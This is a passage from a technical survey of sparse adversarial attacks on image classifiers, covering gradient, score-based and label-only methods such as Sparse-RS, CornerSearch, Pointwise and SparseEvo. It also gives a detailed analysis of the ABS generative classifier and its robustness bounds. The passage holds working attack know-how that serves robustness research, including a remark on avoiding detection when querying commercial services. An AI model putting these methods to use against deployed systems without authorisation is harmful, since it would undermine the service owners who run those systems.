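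Step 4 matters most. Changing GRS to accept every proposal left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. The paper explains why with a simple model in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs 10 helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while one that swaps single pixels at random and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps.

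Sparse-AutoAttack, the benchmark for GRS, is Zhong and Liu's ensemble of Sparse-RS and both variants of Sparse-PGD. Across 18 main tests, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight, level with it in nine and weaker in one, using less than half the ensemble's maximum computation. Each attack also succeeds on some images where the other fails. On XCiT-S12 with 50 pixels, the ensemble left 28.4% of images correctly classified and GRS left 26.4%, but only 23.4% withstood both. Testing with only the strongest sparse attack of late 2026 therefore overstates robustness by a few percentage points on some networks.

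### Groups of pixels and other norms

Sparse changes can be clustered as well as scattered. A sticker covers adjacent pixels, and a screen fault may disable a whole row. In group-sparse attacks, sparsity is the number of such regions changed rather than the number of individual pixels.

Zhong and Liu extend Sparse-PGD to groups of pixels by changing what the mask selects. The attack scores possible positions, picks the best $k$, and places a fixed pattern, such as a 3-by-3 square, a row or the letter A, at each. A pixel covered by two patterns is treated like any other chosen pixel. The rest of the algorithm stays nearly the same. Requiring the changed pixels to be grouped hardly protected an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.9% clean accuracy. Changing a single row left 1.0% of images correctly classified, and changing one 5-by-5 square left 1.7%.

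Heshmati and colleagues let the attack find the shape of the region as well. Their method, ATOS, uses a smooth count much like σ-zero's but applies it to groups:

$$r(\delta) = \sum_{\text{groups}} \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{group}} \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

If the three channels of a pixel form a group and $\sigma = 0.1$, changing one channel by 0.3 counts as 0.99 and changing all three by 0.3 counts as 1.00. The second and third channels add only 0.01, so the attack in effect counts changed pixels rather than changed channels. With larger groups that overlap, neighbouring changes share groups and add less to the total than scattered ones, so the attack gathers its changes into patches. A further penalty keeps the largest changes small. ATOS fooled the networks on every image of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as expected of an attack with no fixed limit on its size.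 According to Heshmati and colleagues, earlier group attacks either failed more often or didn't always produce coherent regions.

Other recent work on scattered changes has looked for better ways to handle the number of changed pixels. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) attacked a small MNIST network on 100 images and needed to change about 11 pixels on average, compared with 17 for a standard ℓ0 method. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin et al. (2025) use a new parameterisation of the perturbation to approximate the NP-hard ℓ0 problem, and report sparser results than earlier attacks.

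Another option is to replace the strict count of changed values with a norm that only favours sparsity. Results for norms between ℓ0 and ℓ1 have been discouraging. The PDPGD attack uses relaxations such as ℓ1/2, which shrink small changes without making them exactly zero. In the tests by Cinà and colleagues, it changed a median of 63 values on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 11 for σ-zero.

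Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied attacks using norms from ℓ1 to ℓ2 on nine network designs and four image datasets. For each norm, they chose the budget that cut a network's accuracy to a third of its clean value, so that all the attacks were equally damaging. They object to ℓ0 because it counts a change too faint to see the same as a complete flip, so they measured sparsity by how concentrated the total change is in a few pixels. They also measured smoothness, by how little blurring alters the perturbation. Norms with $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness. This is useful to an attacker who wants changes that are hard to notice, but not to one with a strict limit on the number of pixels, since these attacks may still change any number of pixels slightly.

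## Attacks that need only the model's answers

Gradient masking can't mislead black-box attacks, the score-based and decision-based kinds, because they use only the scores or labels that the model returns.

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked two adversarially trained MNIST networks, changing at most 15 pixels per image, and measured robust accuracy on 500 images.

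| Attack | What it uses | ℓ∞-trained network | ℓ2-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | gradients | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| PGD0 | gradients | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| Pointwise | labels | 1.6% | 73.0% |
| CornerSearch | scores | 0.0% | 55.4% |

The ℓ∞-trained network would have seemed to have 60% robust accuracy if only the two gradient attacks had been run, but its true figure is zero. On the ℓ2-trained network, though, the gradient attack PGD0 was the strongest, so black-box attacks are useful for checking the results of gradient attacks but can't replace them.

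A black-box attack can be run unchanged on models that have no usable gradient. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Another is ABS, which runs an optimisation for every image it classifies. Differentiating through that optimisation takes a great deal of computation.

The drawback of these attacks is the number of queries they need, meaning the number of images the model has to classify. For someone testing their own model, more queries take more computing time. Someone attacking a commercial service also risks detection, since the owner may notice thousands of nearly identical images.

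### The Pointwise attack

Schott and colleagues invented the Pointwise attack to measure ℓ0 robustness using labels alone. It first makes far too many changes, then undoes as many as it can:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, until the model mislabels the image.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time. Reset each to its original value and query the model. If the image is still misclassified, keep the reset. Otherwise put the change back.
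3. Go through the remaining changed pixels again, and stop when a full pass resets none of them.

The later passes matter because a noisy pixel may happen to push the classifier towards the true label. Resetting that pixel can allow another reset that failed earlier to succeed.

The final set of changes is locally minimal, since resetting any single pixel would restore the correct label, but it may not be the smallest possible set. Suppose a linear classifier errs when the changes add up to at least 5 points against the true label. Changing pixel A adds 5 points, and changing B, C or D adds 2 points each, so the smallest attack changes only A. If the noise has changed all four, for a total of 11 points, and the attack resets A first, the remaining 6 points still cause an error. Resetting any other pixel would then leave only 4 points and restore the correct label, so the attack ends with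 three changed pixels instead of one.

If Pointwise tries A first, the total falls to 6 and the image stays misclassified, so it keeps the reset. Resetting B, C or D would then leave only 4 points, so it stops with three changed pixels. If it tries B first, the total falls to 9. It can then reset C and D but not A, which leaves the one-pixel attack. With a random order, it tries A first a quarter of the time.

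The result depends on the noise as well as the order of resets. Pointwise never adds a pixel after the first step, so if the noise misses A, no order of resets can find the best attack. If the noise always includes B, C and D but includes A only half the time, a single run finds the one-pixel attack with probability 1/2 × 3/4, or 37.5%. The chance that ten runs with fresh noise all miss it is less than 1%. Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times per image and kept the smallest result, which takes ten times as many queries.

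They also ran salt-and-pepper noise on its own, which shows how much the resetting achieves. An ordinary MNIST network had a median adversarial distance of 44 pixels under noise and 9 under Pointwise. For the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues the distance fell from 13.5 to 4, and for a nearest-neighbour classifier from 161 to 10. (The ABS models had the largest distances under Pointwise.)

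### Searching with the model's scores

An attacker who can see the model's scores can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses scores to search for the most extreme sparse attack, a change to a single pixel.

Their one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 children per round using

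$$x_{\text{child}} = x_{r_1} + 0.5\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3}),$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are three different candidates chosen at random. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, but the standard formula takes the difference.) Each child competes only with its own parent and replaces it if the model's scores are better for the attacker. Comparing children only with their parents keeps the population varied. The attack runs for at most 100 rounds.

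The best-known results are success rates of 64% to 73% on three CIFAR-10 networks. Su and colleagues measured these on a version of the test set from the competition website Kaggle, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images, and they included images that the networks already misclassified. On correctly classified images from the original test set, the success rates were 23%, 35% and 31%. On ImageNet, the attack fooled an older network, AlexNet, on 16% of images.

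A one-pixel attack on the Kaggle images took 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average, depending on the network. Trying random pixels and colours worked on 50%, 42% and 16% of the same images on the three networks, so differential evolution helped most on the third, where vulnerable pixels were rarer.

CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, replaces the evolving population with a systematic first pass that tries every pixel at every extreme colour. A colour pixel has eight extreme colours, with each channel at 0 or 1, which are the corners of the cube of possible colours. On CIFAR-10 this takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries, fewer than the one-pixel attack used on average. The pass checks every position, but it could miss a one-pixel attack that needs an intermediate colour.

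If no single change works, CornerSearch combines several:

1. For each wrong class, rank the one-pixel changes by how much they raised that class's score relative to the true class's. Make one more ranking for an attack towards any wrong class.
2. Draw $k$ changes from the top $N$ of a ranking, choosing the change in position $i$ with probability $(2N-2i+1)/N^2$, and apply them together.
3. Try 1,000 such combinations per ranking. If all of them fail, increase $k$ by one.

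With $N = 100$, the first change on the list is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. The ranking can be misleading because pixels interact, but the random draws give lower-ranked pixels some chance. Each draw is also independent of earlier ones, so the attack can't get stuck with a bad early choice.

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with earlier attacks on ordinary networks. The table shows the median number of pixels changed.

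| Attack | Uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | gradients | 46 | 47 |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | gradients | 44 | 11 |
| SparseFool | gradients | 12 | 12 |
| Pointwise, ten runs | labels | 8 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | scores | 7 | 2 |

Pointwise came within one pixel of CornerSearch despite using only the model's predicted labels. Both beat every gradient attack in the table, partly because the gradient attacks of the time were weak.

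CornerSearch's weakness is the number of queries it needs. On CIFAR-10, each value of $k$ takes up to 10,000 queries, so a search up to the limit of 50 pixels can take almost 500,000. On ImageNet the first pass alone takes about 400,000, because each image has 50,176 pixels.

### Sparse-RS and its successors

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the first pass and relied on random search instead. For a budget of $k$ pixels, the attack works like this:

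1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and set each to a random corner colour.
2. Swap some of them for unused pixels, and give the new ones random corner colours.
3. Query the model. Keep the swap if the true class's lead over the other classes has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the model errs or the queries run out, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

Every candidate uses the full pixel budget and extreme colours, so the attack never needs to project an image back into the allowed set. That projection caused many problems for PGD0.

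It may seem surprising that random swaps can work with so many pixels to choose from. Croce and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier whose $d$ input values are each 0 or 1. Suppose the attack succeeds once all $k$ of its changes are among the $m$ most useful, and that it swaps one at a time. If $i$ of its changes are already useful, a random swap removes a useless one with probability $(k-i)/k$ and adds a useful one with probability $(m-i)/(d-k)$. Adding up the expected waiting times gives

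$$\text{expected queries} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{k}{k-i}\cdot\frac{d-k}{m-i}.$$

Random search would need about 14,500 queries to find the best 12 pixels to change in a 784-pixel image. Finding any 12 of the best 100 takes about 310 queries, less than half the 784 needed to test every pixel once. Random search therefore needs far fewer queries when many different sets of pixels would fool the model than when only a few would. Real networks aren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.

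Croce and colleagues compared attacks that could change 50 pixels of an ImageNet image, about 0.1% of the total. With up to 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the error rates of VGG and ResNet to 98.2% and 95.8%. PGD0 reached 87.0% and 81.2% with full access to the gradients, and CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0% with 600,000 queries. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG on every image it had classified correctly, using a median of 25 queries and a mean of 171.

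Sparse-RS's lead over white-box attacks was much smaller when the budget counted channel values instead of pixels. With 50 values, it beat the best gradient attack by 3.2 percentage points on VGG and 1.6 on ResNet. These comparisons predate Sparse-PGD and σ-zero, and σ-zero later beat Sparse-RS in most of its inventors' tests. Still, Sparse-RS exposed weaknesses that older tests had missed. On an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 24 pixels, it raised the error rate to 85.7%, compared with 68.7% for PGD0 and 59.3% for CornerSearch. It also found far more errors in ABS and Binary-ABS than Pointwise had.

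The same framework can search for patches by moving a square around the image and changing its colours. It fooled VGG on 87.8% of images with 20-by-20-pixel patches, using a median of 429 queries. A white-box patch attack succeeded on 98.3%, so access to gradients did help in this case.

Sparse-RS stores only its current set of pixels, so a failed swap doesn't inform later ones. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) introduces an attack of the same name, designed to need fewer queries. The attack uses a Bayesian framework to estimate from the model's scores which pixels matter, updates those estimates as answers come in, and draws new masks of pixels accordingly. The paper reports a much higher success rate than Sparse-RS on ImageNet at several budgets of up to 10,000 queries. In July 2026, *Random Logit Scaling*, which proposes a defence, still described BruSLeAttack as the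 state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

That defence multiplies the model's raw scores by a random factor before they reach the user. The label stays the same, but an attacker can no longer tell whether a change in the scores came from the new pixels or from the random factor. A score-based attack may then fail even though the model is no more robust than before, much as a gradient attack fails under gradient masking. The defence does not affect attacks that use only labels.

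### When the model returns only a label

Label-only attacks need more queries than score-based attacks because most changes to an image don't alter its label, so most queries return the same answer. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, strong score-based attacks can succeed within dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

Pointwise is especially slow when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Random noise is unlikely to produce that label, so the attack has to start from a real image of the target class, which differs from the original in almost every pixel. On ImageNet, resetting every pixel once would take about 50,000 queries.

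*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes SparseEvo, an attack that can reset many pixels to their original values at once. It represents a candidate as a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry per pixel. A 0 keeps the original pixel and a 1 copies the pixel at the same position from the starting image, so the attack doesn't search over colours. In each round it combines the best candidate with two others, changes some of the remaining 1s to 0s, and queries the model once. The new candidate replaces the worst one in the population if it is better.

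In one example, SparseEvo made a network classify a traffic light as a street sign by changing 78 of 50,176 pixels. Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needed far fewer queries than Pointwise, and that its success rate with a limited number of queries was comparable to that of white-box PGD0. Fixing the colours makes the search much smaller, but the result then depends on the starting image, because SparseEvo can't find other colours that would fool the model more easily.

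*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, November 2026), the newest attack of this kind, also begins with a misclassified image and resets parts of it in groups, but it adjusts the group size as it proceeds. Each group normally contains 0.2% of the values still changed. With 3,000 changed values, the attack resets about six at a time, and with fewer than 500 it resets them one at a time. Large groups save queries early on, when most changes are unnecessary, but later they nearly always include a change the attack needs.

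RLGPA can try the smallest changes first, try groups with large changes first, or favour values from earlier successful resets. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attack, chooses among these orders and among three group sizes. Zhou and colleagues tested RLGPA on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each type of attack. The table gives the median share of values changed.

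| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 500 | 0.59% | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 2,000 | 22.4% | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 20,000 | 65.6% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

Pointwise does very badly when the attacker chooses the label, as expected. But when any wrong label will do, it has a lower median than SparseEvo on both datasets, which doesn't fit the claim that SparseEvo is much more efficient in both settings. The median hides some failures, though. On ImageNet, SparseEvo succeeded by changing less than 1% of values on 87.5% of images, while Pointwise did so on only 80%.

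RLGPA had the best medians in all four tests, but with half as many queries it did much worse than SparseEvo on CIFAR-10 when the attack had to produce a chosen label. σ-zero, which has full access to gradients, needed about a quarter to a half as many changes as RLGPA. This gap roughly measures how far a label-only attack can overestimate robustness on networks whose gradients work normally.

RLGPA may not need its reinforcement learning. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full method changed a median of 24.5 values. A fixed rule that always favoured previously successful values changed 25.5, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rebuilding the groups during the attack mattered far more, since keeping the original groups raised the median to 128.

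Researchers have also begun to use these methods beyond classification. *SegPAR*, from August 2026, attacks segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image. The paper redefines success for Pointwise and SparseEvo because a segmentation model can be wrong about only part of an image. In a test on one model for street scenes, each attack used about 1,000 queries. Pointwise lowered a standard accuracy score, based on the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0.80 to 0.43, while SparseEvo lowered it to 0.23 and SegPAR to 0.10. SegPAR also changed the fewest pixels.

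### What people now use as a test

No single test is standard, because the right attack depends on what the tester can see. For networks with usable gradients, the closest to a standard is Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes Sparse-RS to catch cases where gradients are misleading. Sparse-RS has largely replaced CornerSearch and the one-pixel attack in this role. Both need more queries and find fewer errors at realistic query limits.

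Zhong and Liu point out that even Sparse-RS usually needs thousands of queries per image, which makes it hard to use on large datasets. The median of 25 queries on ImageNet came from an ordinary network with a large pixel budget, and robust networks take much longer to attack. Stopping a black-box attack early can therefore make a robust network look more robust than it is.

Pointwise and SparseEvo are still the usual baselines in 2026 for attacking models that return only labels. RLGPA is stronger but very new. Zhou and colleagues left score-based attacks out of their query comparison because a full set of scores gives an attacker much more information than a label. A tester who has scores but no gradients can run both score-based and label-only attacks, and should run both if the scores might be unreliable.

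## How ABS and Binary-ABS classify an image

ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, has ten generative models, one per digit. For each model, ABS searches for the generated image that is closest to the input. It scores the model by how close the match is, with a penalty if the generated image is unusual for that digit, and picks the digit whose model scores highest. Binary-ABS does nearly the same after rounding every pixel to black or white.

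### Bayes' rule

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$, directly. It can use any pattern that separates the labels in the training images, even one that has little to do with the shape of a digit. Wiyatno and colleagues mention one explanation of adversarial examples, that the attack moves an image away from the region where natural images lie. Training gives a network little guidance about how to classify images outside that region.

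A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$ instead, which is how likely someone writing the digit $y$ would be to produce exactly the image $x$. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the label is, which is about the same for all ten digits in MNIST. The denominator $p(x)$ is also the same for every label, so the most probable label is the one with the largest $p(x \mid y)$.

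Suppose the model of 7 gives an image a likelihood of 6, in some unit, the model of 1 gives it 2, and the others give it almost 0. The probability that the image is a 7 is then 6/8, or 75%. This probability depends only on the ratios between the likelihoods, so a scribble that looked like no digit would also get 75% if all the likelihoods were a billion times smaller. ABS needs an extra step to deal with such images.

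The main difficulty is modelling $p(x \mid y)$ well. Naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier, treats the pixels as independent once the label is known. This assumption is badly wrong for handwriting, where a white pixel in the middle of a stroke usually has white neighbours, and naive Bayes does poorly on natural images too. ABS uses a neural network to model how the pixels depend on one another.

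### The variational autoencoder

The network is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which models each image as the result of two steps. The first step draws a short list of numbers $z$, called the latents, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second step uses a neural network called the decoder to turn $z$ into an image $G(z)$, then adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ (unrelated to the σ of σ-zero) to each pixel. ABS uses eight latents per digit. Nobody assigns them meanings, but in a model of handwriting they typically end up controlling features such as slant and thickness.

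The likelihood of an image is an average over all the latents that might have produced it:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

This is too much to compute directly. Even a coarse grid with 20 values for each of the eight latents has about 26 billion points, and nearly all of them produce a drawing that looks nothing like $x$.

A VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which takes the image and returns a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the latents that plausibly produced it. *Adversarial Variational Bayes* (2017) describes a VAE as having three parts: the generative model, the prior distribution $p(z)$ over latents, and the encoder, which is an approximate inference model.

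The encoder makes it possible to average over only the latents that matter. Dividing by $q$ corrects for sampling them more often than the prior would:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. (The average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.7, while the two logarithms average 1.) Splitting up the right-hand side gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

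$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from the latents that the encoder produces. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Here it grows when the encoder has to use latents that are unlikely under the prior.

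The gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood depends on the encoder. Tonnaer writes the exact log-likelihood as the ELBO plus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of latents given the image, so a perfect encoder would reduce the gap to zero.

Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO. Schott and colleagues trained a separate VAE for each digit. They started the KL penalty at ten times its normal weight and reduced it to normal over 50 passes through the training images. They chose eight latents by tuning the number until the whole classifier was about 99% accurate on test images.

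### One digit through ABS

ABS uses the encoder only for training. To classify an image, it searches for good latents using only the decoders. The encoder could supply latents quickly, but it is a neural network, so an attacker could fool it into returning poor latents for the correct digit.

Take a handwritten 7. For each of the ten digit models, ABS does the following:

1. Try 8,000 random latent points and compute the score of each resulting drawing.
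2. Take the best of them as a starting point.
3. Improve it with 50 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each latent.
4. Record the final score.

This comes to 80,000 drawings and 500 gradient steps for one image. The search includes random points because gradient descent from a single start can get stuck on a mediocre drawing when a much better one exists.

Leaving out constants that are the same for all ten digits, the score of digit $c$ is

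$$S_c(x) = \max_z \left[-\frac{\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(z, \sigma_q)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, 1)\big)\right].$$

This is the ELBO, simplified by using the single best latent point instead of an average over many and by fixing the width $\sigma_q$ of the distribution around that point. The first term comes from the Gaussian noise, which makes the log-likelihood fall as the squared difference between the drawing and the image grows.

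With the width fixed, the formula gets simpler still. The KL penalty equals $\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2$ plus a constant $K_0$, the penalty at $z = 0$. Maximising the score is therefore the same as minimising a cost,

$$E_c(x) = \min_z \Big[\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\|z\|_2^2\Big], \qquad S_c(x) = -K_0 - \frac{E_c(x)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Schott and colleagues don't write the score this way, but it follows from their definition and makes the rest easier to see. Here is how three of the models might do on the 7, with invented numbers and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$:

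| Digit model | Squared error | $\|z\|_2^2$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 24 |

The model of 2 produces the closest drawing, but only by using latents with a squared length of 32, compared with an average of 8 for latents sampled from the prior. The drawing is a 2 so distorted that it looks like a 7. The penalty for using such latents outweighs the closer match, so ABS classifies the image as a 7.

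Missing the best drawing for a digit can only make that digit's score too low. If this happens to the correct digit, ABS can misclassify an image that its generative models would have classified correctly with a better search.

### From scores to probabilities

ABS turns the ten scores into probabilities with

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha S_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha S_c(x)} + \eta\big)}.$$

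With $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, this would be Bayes' rule for ten equally common digits, with each score in place of a log-likelihood. The scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences in score affect confidence. The offset $\eta$ adds the same small amount of evidence to every digit. Schott and colleagues used $\alpha = 440$ and $\eta = 0.000039$, chosen partly so that the median confidence would be 90%. Neither constant changes which digit ranks first, so neither affects accuracy.

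The offset matters for images that resemble no digit. Compare two images for which one digit leads the other nine by 7 after scaling:

| Scaled score of the best digit | Scaled score of the others | Confidence without $\eta$ | Confidence with $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −12 | 99% | 94% |
| −20 | −27 | 99% | 10% |

Every model fit the second image poorly, even the best one. Without the offset $\eta$, ABS would still be 99% confident in the best digit. With the offset, all ten digits get a probability of about 10%, because the $\eta$ added for each digit is about $e^{-10}$, while the best digit's own contribution is only $e^{-20}$.

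Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and changing it to raise the probability of a chosen digit to at least 90%. An ordinary network and the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues both reached that level on images no person would recognise, but ABS did not.

The other networks also had offsets, so the offset alone doesn't explain the result. The ordinary network's offset was 143,900, so one raw score of about 16 is enough for 90% confidence if the other scores are low. A noise image can produce such a score because a network's raw scores have no upper limit that depends on what the image looks like. In ABS, a digit gets a high score only if its model can generate something close to the image without using unusual latents.

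### What Binary-ABS adds

Binary-ABS uses the same trained VAEs as ABS but makes two changes at test time. First, it rounds each pixel to 0 if its value is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. This loses little information on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white, and both ABS and Binary-ABS are 99.0% accurate on clean images.

The second change multiplies each digit's score by a weight. Schott and colleagues found the weights by a line search on training accuracy, and they all lie between 0.96 and 1.06. The weights correct for small biases among the ten models, each of which was trained on only one digit. The digit 3 has the largest weight, 1.06, and the digit 5 has one of the smallest, 0.96, assuming the published list runs in order from 0 to 9.

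When the scores are negative, a weight above 1 lowers a class's score. Suppose an ambiguous image scores −10.0 under the model of 3 and −10.8 under the model of 5. Weighting changes these to −10.6 and −10.4, so the answer changes from 3 to 5. The weights cannot change the answer when the lead is more than about 10%.

### A lower bound in ℓ2

Unlike the scores of ordinary networks, this score can't change abruptly, because for any fixed drawing it depends only on the distance between the drawing and the image. Schott and colleagues use this to estimate how large an ℓ2 change must be before it can fool ABS.

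Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ with ℓ2 size $\varepsilon$ to a clean image. Let $r$ be the distance from the clean image to the drawing chosen for the correct digit, and let $d$ be the distance from the clean image to the nearest drawing that a wrong digit's model can produce.

The correct digit can always keep its old drawing, which is now at most $r + \varepsilon$ away. Its score therefore satisfies

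$$S_y(x+\delta) \ge S_y(x) - \frac{\varepsilon r}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The wrong digit's drawings all started at least $d$ away, so none of them can now be nearer than $d - \varepsilon$. Its latent penalty is at least $K_0$, so as long as $\varepsilon \le d$,

$$S_c(x+\delta) \le -K_0 - \frac{(d-\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The attack can't succeed while the first limit is above the second. Setting them equal, the $\varepsilon^2$ terms cancel, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

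$$\varepsilon = \frac{d^2 + 2\sigma^2\big(S_y(x) + K_0\big)}{2(d + r)} = \frac{d^2 - E_y(x)}{2(d+r)}.$$

The bound for the image is the smallest such value over the nine wrong digits, or zero if that is negative.

If the correct digit's latent penalty is also $K_0$, its cost is $r^2$ and the bound becomes $(d - r)/2$. The difference in distance is halved because the attacker can do no better than move the image straight towards the wrong drawing and directly away from the right one. Each unit of movement then reduces the difference by two units.

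The bound is pessimistic because it uses the smallest possible latent penalty for every wrong digit. In the example of the 7, the model of 9 gives $(16 - 12)/(2 \times 7)$, or about 0.29, if it has no closer drawing than the one in the table. The model of 2 has a drawing with a squared error of only 8, which makes the numerator negative, so the bound for the image is zero. However, the image was not close to being classified as a 2, because that drawing requires unusual latents.

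Keeping the penalties fixes this. The cost $E_c$ is a squared distance in a larger space, whose coordinates are the 784 pixels and the eight latents scaled by $\sigma$. Moving the image by $\varepsilon$ can't change that distance by more than $\varepsilon$, so no ℓ2 change smaller than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{E_c(x)} - \sqrt{E_y(x)}\Big)$$

can make a wrong digit $c$ overtake the correct one. For the 7, the closest rival is now the 9, and the bound is $(\sqrt{20} - \sqrt{12})/2$, or about 0.50. (This version is not in the paper either. It isn't always the larger of the two.)

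Schott and colleagues estimate that their bound averages 0.690 ± 0.005 for ABS and 0.601 ± 0.005 for Binary-ABS over the MNIST test set. They compare these averages with a mean guarantee of 0.48 for an adversarially trained network of similar accuracy.

The reported bounds are estimates, not proofs. The formula needs the nearest image that each wrong model could produce, and the search may miss it, which would make $d$ and therefore the bound too large. Large errors are probably rare, since there are only eight latents and the search uses thousands of starting points. The margin of 0.005 doesn't rule them out, because it only measures variation between ten runs with different random seeds, all of which could have missed the same image.

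The figure for Binary-ABS has a further problem because its derivation has no rounding step. The derivation limits changes to the image that the generative models receive, which in Binary-ABS is the rounded image. Raising a grey pixel from 0.49 to 0.50 changes the original by 0.01 but the rounded image by 1. An attacker who finds many such pixels could change the rounded image substantially within an ℓ2 budget of 0.601.

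Even if these bounds hold, they don't guarantee robustness to sparse attacks. Flipping $k$ pixels between black and white is a change of ℓ2 size $\sqrt{k}$, so flipping even one pixel is a change of size 1, which exceeds the average bound of 0.690.

### Why changing a few pixels does little

A better way to reason about sparse attacks is to count pixels from the start. Schott and colleagues don't give this argument, but it needs only $E_c$ and the fact that their decoder's last layer is a sigmoid. Every pixel the decoder outputs therefore lies between 0 and 1, as does every pixel of the image, so the squared error at any pixel is at most 1.

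Changing one pixel can then raise or lower the cost of any given drawing by at most 1. The cost of the best drawing can't change by more than that either. If the attacker changes $k$ pixels, the correct digit's cost rises by at most $k$ and a wrong digit's falls by at most $k$, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $2k$. In terms of the scores, which divide the cost by $2\sigma^2$, the limit is

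$$\Big|\big[S_y(x+\delta) - S_c(x+\delta)\big] - \big[S_y(x) - S_c(x)\big]\Big| \le \frac{k}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, class 7 had a loss of 12 and the next-best class had a loss of 20. Changing three pixels can narrow this gap of 8 by at most 6, so no three-pixel attack can work, whatever values it uses. Changing four pixels could at best produce a tie. The ℓ2 bounds for the same image were 0 and 0.50, too small to rule out even one flipped pixel.

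The limit assumes exact inference, meaning that ABS always finds the best drawing, but the real search sometimes won't. Changing a few pixels might then lead it to a much worse drawing of the correct digit, and the score could drop by more than the limit for $k$ pixels. The limit is therefore a reason to expect robustness to sparse attacks, but it doesn't certify the program that Schott and colleagues built.

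An ordinary network has no such limit, since training can give a handful of pixels as much influence as it likes. The two linear classifiers from earlier are a good guide here. For fixed drawings $G$ of the correct digit and $G'$ of a wrong one, ABS actually is a linear classifier:

$$\|G' - x\|_2^2 - \|G - x\|_2^2 = 2\,x\cdot(G - G') + \text{constant}.$$

Each pixel's weight is twice the difference between the two drawings at that pixel. Its magnitude is never more than 2, and it is close to 2 or −2 wherever one drawing has ink and the other has none. ABS therefore resembles the classifier with even weights. An attacker who flipped pixels had to flip many to fool that classifier, but a tiny shift of every pixel also fooled it.

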